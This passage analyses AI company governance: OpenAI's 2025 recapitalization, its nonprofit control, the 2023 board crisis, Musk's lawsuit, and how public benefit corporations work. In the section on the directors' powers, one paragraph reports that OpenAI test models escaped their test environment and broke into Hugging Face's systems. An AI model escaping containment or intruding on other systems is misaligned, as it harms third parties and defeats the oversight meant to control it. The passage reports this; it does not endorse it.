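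The calculation depends heavily on the caps, though. Mowshowitz himself thinks Levine's figure was too low, and that figure leaves out later investments. If every cap had risen by 20% a year, investors could have collected almost $1.7 trillion after ten years. In the same gamble, the old claim would then be worth only $79 billion, and the new stake would be a bargain. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, concluded that outsiders could not fully judge the price without the terms of the caps and the warrant. The group thought the Foundation was unlikely to have received full value.

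Taylor (2025) argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation gained a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. This is an advantage over a claim that pays out only after investors have received hundreds of billions of dollars, because the Foundation can sell shares and spend the money while it might still affect how AI develops. OpenAI also notes that the board had help from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously.

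OpenAI's argument that it needed new capital is less persuasive as a defence of the price the nonprofit got. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors while keeping the caps on money it had already received. Lifting the old caps brought in no cash by itself. One reader replied that investors had put in money on the understanding that OpenAI would become a normal company, and that without those investors the company would be worth less than the stake the nonprofit received. SoftBank's conditions and Microsoft's veto partly support that reply, because they may show that the nonprofit had to give something up, without establishing that the price was fair.

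No court has settled the dispute. Musk sought $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm (Daily Sabah, *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits*). A judge dismissed his case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The attorneys general of California and Delaware had already agreed not to oppose the exchange, in return for conditions on safety and control. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The old claim would probably have gained value too, so the increase doesn't refute the critics.

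The exchange also changed how much caution costs the nonprofit. Suppose a six-month delay to a model reduces OpenAI's value by $10 billion. With 2% of the profits, the nonprofit would have lost $200 million, but with 26% of the stock it loses $2.6 billion. If investors had already reached their caps under the old terms, it would have lost the whole $10 billion. Caution was therefore less expensive for the nonprofit under the old terms only while investors were far from their caps.

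*Not For Private Gain* warns that the warrant could make the Foundation favour speed when the public needs caution. But the warrant depends on the share price after 15 years, so a short delay now would have little effect on it unless a rival used the time to overtake OpenAI.

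## Nonprofit control of a company with outside investors

OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2025 removed the limit on investors' returns, but the nonprofit kept the right to choose the company's directors. That right protects the public only if the nonprofit's board can use it against the wishes of managers, staff and investors. In November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but agreed to reinstate him four days later under pressure from staff and investors.

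### Formal and real control

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), separated the right to decide from effective control over the decision. In their model, effective control depends on who has the information. Suppose Ben's board has to decide whether Larch should release a product. The board has a probability E of learning enough on its own to know what it wants, and the chief executive has a probability e. A board that knows what it wants gets its way. A board that doesn't know accepts the chief executive's recommendation, because guessing could be disastrous and her aims are fairly close to its own. She therefore has real control with probability:

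(1 − E)e

If Ben's board has a 10% chance of knowing enough to decide (E = 0.1) and she has a 90% chance (e = 0.9), she settles 81% of decisions and the board settles 10%, even though the board has the legal right to make every decision. In the other 9%, nobody knows enough to act. If the board hires its own testers and E rises to 0.5, her share falls to 45%.

In the model, a chief executive puts less effort into finding good projects when the board supervises her more closely, because she expects it to overrule her. Investors might therefore prefer a board that rarely interferes.

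A board needs the cooperation of the people who carry out its decisions, as well as information. Even if it knows exactly what it wants, it can fail if they refuse or leave.

### November 2023

OpenAI's board had about as much legal power as a board can have. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware in December 2015, created a non-stock corporation, so no shareholders could vote directors out. The directors chose their own successors and controlled the capped-profit company.

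On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him. Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Four days after the dismissal, Stokel-Walker writes, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were leaving the board.

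No court reversed the board's decision, but the directors gave way because they would have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff, which would not have served their mission either. Suppose Ben thinks replacing Larch's chief executive would cut the harm from its next product from $2 million to $1 million. If the engineers follow her to a rival that tests less, the product will come out anyway and do $3 million of harm. Dismissing her then reduces the expected harm only if the engineers are more likely than not to stay. Ben has the same legal right to dismiss her whether the chance that they stay is 90% or 5%.

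Investors had little legal power over the board, but one of them, Microsoft, made the staff's threat to leave credible because it could employ them and supply them with computing power. Not For Private Gain, a group that later opposed the restructuring, cites a Reuters report that investors also considered suing the board. The investors might have struggled to win because the company's operating agreement put the charitable mission first. Employees had financial interests in the company, so loyalty to Altman was probably not their only motive.

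The new board commissioned an independent review, which found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The events of November 2023 are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board stopped a release because tests had revealed a danger. Staff who rejected an unexplained dismissal might accept a delay if they could read the test results themselves. A delay would also be easier for them to accept than the loss of their chief executive.

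But trust and safety are hard to separate, because a board gets much of its information from the chief executive and can't judge what he tells it about safety if he isn't candid. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this lowers E, the probability that the board is informed. Toner and McCauley testified about the dismissal in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Gioino reports that former directors said Altman had misled them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), witnesses called him dishonest. The jury didn't have to decide whether they were right.

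### The plan to end nonprofit control

Less than a year later, OpenAI planned to take control away from the nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* dates the first news of the plan to September 2024. Under the proposal OpenAI published that December, a public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit paid for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

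OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because its nonprofit was a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024. California Attorney General Rob Bonta asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

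Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued in April 2025 that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it. It argued that a charity with that purpose could not give up control over how OpenAI develops AGI, even for a great deal of money.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to prompting from Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI may also have had a defensive motive, since a right that protects a mission from investors can also protect managers from them. According to Not For Private Gain, the *Financial Times* had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk.

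Not For Private Gain still objected in a follow-up letter because directors of an ordinary PBC would not have to put the mission first, although the existing company's operating agreement required this. In a letter to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI (2025) said that many of the legal arguments against it would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The attorneys general nevertheless required directors to put the mission first as one of their conditions, though only on safety and security.

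The table, based on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows what changed.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the mission comes before profit | All decisions | No decisions | Safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit's power over the company | Control of management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can block unsafe releases |
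| The attorneys general's reach | All operations, through the nonprofit | Almost none | The nonprofit's powers and 20 specific commitments |
| Special right for the nonprofit to govern AGI | Yes | None mentioned | No |

Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 proposal, but "a significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier control of management. The group regretted that the mission-first duty did not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and the mission could conflict, such as lobbying.

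The nonprofit's loss of the right to govern AGI could matter most if OpenAI succeeds in building it. Microsoft's earlier licence excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Transformer reports that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any with human-level intelligence. It also reports that an independent panel must confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

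### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the commitments in detail, and Delaware obtained nearly the same ones. The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N. While it keeps that stock, its board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC and can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or, with narrow exceptions, create other stock with voting rights over directors.

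Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and they can't choose the replacements. The Foundation's ordinary shares make a two-thirds vote difficult to reach. If each share has one vote and the Foundation holds 26%, as it did in October 2025, removal would need about 90% of the other votes. If its stake fell to 10%, removal would need about 74% of them.

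On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If Larch had such a rule, its directors could not reject six months of tests on the grounds that the delay would cost Ana $400,000, but they could still argue that the delay would harm the mission. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company must publish and follow, includes technical leadership as well as long-term safety. A director who believes that humanity is safer with OpenAI in the lead can therefore vote to hurry without considering shareholders.

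In the Charter, the company also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, and says it would need to be there to be legally binding.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It also has authority over how the company develops models. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee an effective right of approval, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the September 2024 document that defines the committee's powers.

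| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | The Foundation, through its Class N stock; the attorneys general, if OpenAI breaks the agreement | Most of the people who would use the power sit on both boards |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general | OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions count |
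| The committee can halt a release | The committee and the Foundation, under the contract; the attorneys general, if the committee neglects its duty | The committee has to learn of the danger in time |
| Foundation directors act for the mission and the public | The attorneys general | Outsiders rarely see how the directors reached a decision |

California's agreement has only two parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit, and disputes between them go to a state court in San Francisco. The agreement gives users, employees and the public no right to sue. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

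The attorneys general have ways to monitor the company. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights, and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. This notice requirement doesn't cover model releases, so the attorney general might learn of a dangerous release only after it had happened.

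### Whether the directors would use their powers

In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance.

The overlap weakens the power to dismiss directors, since most of the Foundation's directors would be voting on their own jobs. Not For Private Gain argues that this power would be "effectively meaningless" as a way to protect the mission if those directors were loyal mainly to the company. The power would still protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

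On safety questions, the nonprofit's board and the company's board have the same legal duty to the mission, so a person who sits on both does not face conflicting legal duties. The conflict arises earlier, when someone has to decide whether a question is about safety or business. An expensive contract with a military customer could be either, and nearly the same people would make that decision on both boards.

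OpenAI has since added a second director who serves only the Foundation. Paul Christiano, who led its AI alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, joined in September 2026, about a month before the deadline in the agreements. The Foundation made him a member of the Safety and Security Committee and a non-voting observer at the company. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he stays out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

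Christiano could make the committee much better at judging technical claims, which would raise E in Aghion and Tirole's model. He barely changes the balance of votes, because OpenAI added two other new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July. Based on the announced appointments, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

Critics also doubt that the directors are independent of management. The advocacy group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023 and that its nonprofit controlled it only formally. Transformer describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Most of the company's directors must be independent,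 but the board itself decides whether a director's outside interests compromise that independence.

The best evidence of real control comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases, had caused others by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. The power to delay a release may work where dismissing the chief executive failed, because nobody has to resign over a short delay. But his account, as reported, doesn't include the delays' length, cost or reasons, so it doesn't show that the committee could stop a release worth billions of dollars.

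The committee also depends heavily on what the company tells it. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal advisory group assesses each model, and Altman or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe to release. The committee can intervene, but its members are part-time. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

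In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The danger arose before any release, so a power to halt releases would have come too late. The committee's authority over development could have helped, but only if the committee knew about earlier escapes, and OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone told it. OpenAI did say that the committee would oversee the investigation.

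That September, Not For Private Gain could confirm that OpenAI was keeping five of its 20 commitments and presumed that it was keeping eight more. It judged three potentially broken: the duty to put the mission first on safety, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the requirement that most of the company's board be independent. The group is not neutral, since it had opposed the restructuring, but its main complaint was that OpenAI published too little for outsiders to check.

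Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the settlement protects the public better than the earlier proposals did, but she told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The directors can't keep the money themselves, but the Foundation's charitable budget depends on OpenAI's share price, so a delay could mean less money for disease research. The safety rule bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's, but a director might still regard the Foundation's charitable spending as part of the mission.

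The Foundation could reduce this conflict by selling shares and buying other investments, and it would keep its Class N stock. But it would then have fewer ordinary votes to protect a cautious director from removal by other shareholders. It could also lose influence in this way if the company issued new shares to raise money.

### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

The objections so far suggest that OpenAI's directors will do too little, but Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, fears that directors like them could do too much. His paper with Idan Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, is based on the ice-cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, override it to protect the brand's social mission.

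As Gioino recounts, those directors announced in 2021 that they would not renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the distributor permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice-cream business. Fried and Reiter conclude that people with the power to override investors can harm those investors and also defeat their own mission.

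Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who dismissed Altman thought he could not be trusted to lead a safe company, but he is still there and most of them are gone. Prominent safety researchers also left later. Fried thinks the present directors are unlikely to do anything drastic soon, but he says a structure has to work for decades, including under later directors who may be less agreeable.

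OpenAI's investors have less room than Unilever did to bypass the guardians, because any sale of the company needs the Foundation's approval. But in 2023, staff could have had much the same effect as a sale by leaving. Fried's claim that Altman's dismissal made OpenAI less safe is harder to establish. Some researchers might have left anyway, and nobody knows what the old board would have done if it had kept both Altman and its seats.

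Gioino counts three companies that have had guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The count is small partly because it leaves out the Danish foundations that have controlled large companies with outside shareholders for generations, apparently without ruining them. Their record suggests that foundation control isn't inherently unstable. It may be less stable when the controller pursues a goal that costs investors a lot of money, as at Ben & Jerry's, or when a competitor can hire the whole workforce within days.

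### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, an early donor, sued to undo the restructuring, a step the attorneys general had chosen not to take. He had given OpenAI $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He wanted Altman removed and OpenAI's for-profit status ended. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk, who now owned a competitor, had sued because he couldn't control OpenAI.

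After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) reports that the time limit was three years, and Musk filed the case in August 2024. The American Bazaar gives cut-off dates for the alleged harm ranging from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim.

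The jury answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), so the verdict left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. The judge thought there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, and the law professor Shubha Ghosh said in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* that such findings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances. Claims that OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law remained unresolved. In late May, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing for a possible second phase of the trial.

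A time limit on lawsuits works poorly for donors to a charity that changes gradually, because it can expire before they see how much the charity will change. If the limit had started running when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, a donor would have had to sue by 2022, when the nonprofit still had full control and investors' returns were still capped. The attorneys general are in a better position because they have recent written commitments to enforce, and California's agreement expressly reserves the attorney general's rights.

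### What a stock-market listing would change

The verdict removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing. Not For Private Gain said in September that the listing was reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a draft before investors see it, so the proposed terms were not public.

Going public would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation can appoint directors as long as it holds the Class N stock, and the California agreement makes no exception for a public company. The Foundation could give up that stock, but if doing so would change who controls the company, it would first have to notify the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

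OpenAI could come under pressure to change its structure if investors won't pay enough for its shares. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. California's attorney general could refuse, since neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. But a refusal would be harder to defend if OpenAI said it needed the money to keep up with competitors.

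New shares would also reduce the Foundation's percentage of the votes, making it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. And everyone can see a public company's share price. If the committee halted an important release and the price fell by 10%, OpenAI would lose about $85 billion in market value, based on its $852 billion valuation at the time of the verdict. The directors could not lawfully consider that loss in a safety decision, but they would hear about it from shareholders and staff.

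On the other hand, a listing would force OpenAI to tell investors more about how the company is controlled. A prospectus describes shareholders' voting rights and risks, and companies usually have to file their charters and most important contracts alongside it. If OpenAI had to file the committee's contract, outsiders could finally see which decisions it covers. Investors who bought shares after reading that the committee could halt a release would also have less reason to complain if it did.

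## The public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), a legal form the state introduced in 2013. Directors of a PBC have a duty to balance profit with other interests. Whether the form makes an AI company safer depends on what that duty requires and who can enforce it.

### What the law requires

A PBC must name at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. The Delaware Code defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The effect can be artistic, medical, scientific or almost anything else, and the company chooses the wording.

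Anthropic's 2021 certificate, which Willison (2026) found in a collection of Delaware filings, committed the company to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company as outside lawyers, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that later versions refer to "the long-term benefit of humanity". Both wordings treat developing AI as part of the benefit, so a director who wants to build faster can cite them as easily as one who wants to stop.

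The statute gives no weights for balancing this benefit against the interests of stockholders and of the people the company affects. Suppose Larch is a PBC and its directors are considering the extra tests, which would cost stockholders $400,000 and spare strangers $2 million of harm. The directors should delay the release to run the tests if they count a dollar of harm to strangers as equal to more than 20 cents of profit, and release without them if they count it as less. They are free to choose a weight on either side of that threshold.

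A director satisfies her duties to the company and its stockholders if she has informed herself, has no conflict of interest, and makes a choice that someone of "ordinary, sound judgment" could approve. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give her a conflict. A failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the certificate says so or the director has a conflict of interest. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty, so a company that wanted its directors to be liable for neglecting its mission could state in its certificate that a failure to balance counts as bad faith or disloyalty.

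At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted the benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board sets the objectives, picks the standards for measuring them, and assesses the results. Larch could measure its effect on outsiders by counting customer complaints and ignore harm to anyone who isn't a customer. The public has no right to see the statement unless the certificate or bylaws provide for it. Other states typically require a public report every year, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. Many mature PBCs publish one anyway as part of a wider sustainability report, according to Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting*.

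Only stockholders with enough shares can sue to enforce the balance. A casebook on H2O points out that ordinary corporations set no minimum for stockholders who sue on the company's behalf. Stockholders of a private PBC need a 2% stake, which at OpenAI's valuation in May 2026 was worth about $17 billion. While the company stays private, only its largest investors or a big coalition of smaller ones can bring such a suit, and most of them would lose money from a delay. After a listing, anyone with $2 million of stock could sue.

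Users and the public can't sue to enforce a PBC's stated benefit, even if it is meant for them. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) gives the example of a PBC whose charter promises to support a particular city's economy. If the company ignores the promise, the city has no claim.

### Nonprofits, B Corps and ordinary corporations

Unlike a nonprofit, a PBC may pay all its profits to its stockholders, so in Glaeser and Shleifer's model its founder gains as much from skimping on quality as she would in any other company. The form raises quality only if its stated mission makes her feel worse about skimping. It also gives the state attorney general no special role. The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled it. They would not have had that power over a company that had been a PBC from the start. Delaware bars nonprofits without stock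 from merging with PBCs, so a charity like OpenAI's can't become a PBC by merging into one.

People often confuse PBCs with B Corps. "B Corp" is a certification from B Lab, a private nonprofit that checks a company's social and environmental record against its own standards. PBC is a legal status that a company can adopt without any such check. Of the 19 listed PBCs that Dammann studied, 12 had the certification or ran their business through subsidiaries that did. He notes that the certification describes a company's conduct when B Lab assessed it and can't bind the company afterwards.

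A public benefit corporation differs less from an ordinary corporation than it sounds. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must aim at long-term value for stockholders and may help other people only if doing so serves that aim, but courts rarely question how they pursue it. Legal scholars whom Dammann cites think that a board can safely protect workers or neighbours as long as it says that doing so serves stockholders in the long run, even if the claim is empty. An ordinary AI company can therefore pay for a great deal of safety research on the grounds that accidents are bad for business.

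### Three decisions

| Decision | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a model at a cost to profit | Permitted, if directors can link the delay to stockholders' long-term interests | Permitted for the public's sake alone, but not required |
| Accept the highest bid once the board has decided to sell control | Required | Permitted, but not required |
| Release early to match a rival | Permitted | Permitted |

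Larch's directors could delay the March release whether the company was an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation (PBC). In an ordinary corporation, they would say that a scandal might drive customers away. They could say this honestly if the harm would be traceable to Larch, and a catastrophe that ruined the company would be bad for its stockholders too. They could not say it honestly if the harm would never affect the company, for instance if fraudsters used the software and nobody could tell. PBC directors could still delay in that case and write down why, but the PBC form would not stop them from going ahead with the release.

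The PBC form changes the law most in takeovers. Under the Revlon rule, named after a 1986 case about the cosmetics company, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price for stockholders. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis explains the difference using the 2022 sale of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis said, refusing Musk's offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have considered what Musk would do with it.

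A board that hasn't decided to sell doesn't have to accept every generous offer, so Gadinis slightly overstates the ordinary rule. But the board would still have trouble explaining how rejecting an offer for far more than the company was worth served its stockholders, and distrust of the buyer would not be an adequate reason.

This was only a prediction about PBCs until July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) decided *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends money to international students. MPower ran short of cash in January 2025. Two of its lenders, who already held about a quarter of the stock, offered a rescue loan on terms that let them convert their existing debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. The deal would raise the lenders' stake to nearly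 85%. Stockholders with more than half the shares asked for a vote, but the company never held one, and a committee of independent directors approved the deal.

Cook dismissed the stockholders' suit. He held that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price, since that would contradict their duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. If one buyer offered $60 million for Larch and another offered $50 million and promised to keep the safety tests, a PBC board could take the lower bid. Cook left open whether courts should examine such a sale more closely than an everyday decision. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) advises boards to keep using independent committees and advisers, which featured prominently in the outcome.

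The ruling helps the public less than it first appears. The stockholders argued that the committee had never balanced anything and that the record contained no sign of it. Cook replied that they had raised this too late and had offered no facts to support it, though they could have asked to inspect the company's records. A PBC board could therefore accept the $60 million without discussing safety, and win in court unless a large enough stockholder found evidence against it.

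Anyone who objects to an early release faces similar obstacles. Cook read the "sound judgment" test as a test for waste, so a decision fails only if the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up. A release that brings in revenue would probably pass, however reckless it was. He also said that stockholders who claim a board was uninformed must show that it was uninformed about all three interests, and the MPower suit failed because it concerned only the price. Read literally, that requirement would also defeat a stockholder who proved that the directors had studied the profits carefully and ignored the danger. Another judge might not go so far, since the complaint before Cook was only about money.

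Directors who release a model early can also claim that hurrying protects the public from a more careless rival, as they could under OpenAI's mission-first rule. A court is unlikely to second-guess them.

### How PBCs have behaved

*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher et al., 2026) describes *Drakes Landing* as the first decision on the duties of PBC directors in the 13 years since Delaware created the form. The plaintiffs wanted a better price for their shares. The lack of earlier rulings could mean that PBCs keep their promises, but stockholders also have little to gain from suing. Only they can sue a PBC for neglecting the public, and they benefit financially if that neglect makes the company more money.

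Few PBCs have listed their shares. Two of the best known are the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. The software developer Veeva Systems listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. None of these three companies sells a product that could cause a catastrophe. Shortly before Anthropic joined them, Ortutay noted that the listed PBCs were all much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

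Dammann compared the charters of all 19 companies that had traded as PBCs by the end of 2023 with those of ordinary corporations of similar size and age, to see whether the PBCs had done anything to make their commitment harder to abandon. None had made it easier for stockholders to sue over the public benefit, and PBCs limited lawsuits in general as much as the ordinary companies did. The two groups also had similar boards and similar scores from agencies that rate social and environmental performance.

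Dammann found that PBCs paid lower dividends relative to their assets and had smaller liabilities, at 12% of assets on his main measure compared with 24% for the other companies. He suggests that this may leave managers more money for social aims, though he calls the explanation conjecture. The figures cover only 17 PBCs, each in its first year on the market as a PBC, and most companies that young prefer to spend spare cash on growth. The figures can't show whether any of these PBCs gave up profit to prevent harm.

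Investors don't seem to mind the PBC form. *The Future or Fancy* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) counted 295 Delaware PBCs that raised money between 2013 and 2019. Venture capital funds put more than $2.5 billion into them, much of it from leading mainstream firms. Those investors probably expected the public-benefit duty to cost them very little, though they may have been willing to accept lower returns for the public's sake.

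Evidence on reporting is limited. The law professor Haskell Murray studied the reports of early benefit corporations, which is what many states call their version of the form. He also examined why companies failed to produce reports, and he argued for stricter rules.

### Dropping the status

Under Delaware's original law, a company needed the votes of 90% of its shares to become a PBC and two-thirds to stop being one. Since 2020, either change has required only a resolution of the board, which the stockholders normally elect, and the votes of a simple majority of the outstanding shares.

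A company can set a higher threshold, but only four of the 19 companies Dammann studied did so to protect their PBC status. Thirteen of the other fifteen required a larger majority to change other parts of their charters, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause. Dammann partly blames law firms' inexperience with PBCs, because companies whose firms had handled more PBC listings tended to have stronger protections. Nine of the 19 had shares with unequal voting rights, which usually keep founders in control and able to block a conversion for as long as they want.

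Musk's AI company, xAI, shows how quietly a company can drop benefit corporation status. It was founded as a benefit corporation in Nevada to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada's rules were stricter on paper than Delaware's because xAI had to have an outsider assess its record every year and publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. CNBC reported in August 2025 that Nevada state records showed xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, about three months before Musk filed the lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission. A year after the change, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. If journalists who cover the industry hadn't noticed, customers and job applicants who cared about the status probably hadn't either.

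Dammann also worries about hostile buyers. Suppose Larch makes $1 million in annual profit after spending $400,000 a year on extra tests, and similar companies sell for ten times their annual profit. Larch is then worth $10 million. Without the tests, its profit would be $1.4 million and it would be worth $14 million. A buyer could offer the stockholders $12 million, convert Larch into an ordinary corporation, end the tests, and gain $2 million. The more profit a PBC gives up for the public, the more a buyer can make by ending that spending. Larch's directors may lawfully refuse the offer, but stockholders who want to accept it can replace them.

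### What a permission is worth

These weaknesses support the view that the form does little more than permit companies to pursue a public benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. That is also when stockholders have most reason to replace the directors or change the charter. Some critics go further and see the form as a way for companies to look virtuous without giving up much.

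Defenders reply that permission is valuable to a director who would otherwise fear a lawsuit. A Delaware court held in 2010 that directors must promote the company's value for its stockholders. eBay had brought the case against the founders of Craigslist, who had put the website's users ahead of profit. The ruling gives a director of an ordinary corporation a reason to keep her real motives out of the minutes, and a board that can't discuss harm to outsiders frankly may judge it badly. Simmerman and colleagues think that *Drakes Landing* gives PBC directors "significant protection and flexibility" if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and act with a rational purpose. The protection can also extend to other parties in a deal. Once Cook had found that MPower's directors met their duties, the claim that the lenders had helped them breach those duties also failed.

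Defenders of the public benefit corporation are right that the form matters when control of a company is sold, because ordinary directors then have a duty to take the highest price. It matters less in everyday decisions about testing and release, because ordinary directors seldom lose lawsuits over those. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, praised the form in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* as "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with wider goals. But the statute lets a simple majority end that status, so it is durable only if the charter or the shareholders with the votes protect it.

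The permission also protects directors equally whether they hurry or wait. It matters most when directors want to use it and don't depend on stockholders for their seats. The Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Anthropic's founders started with the same basic form, then gave a trust the power to choose most of the board.

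## Anthropic's trust and its share classes

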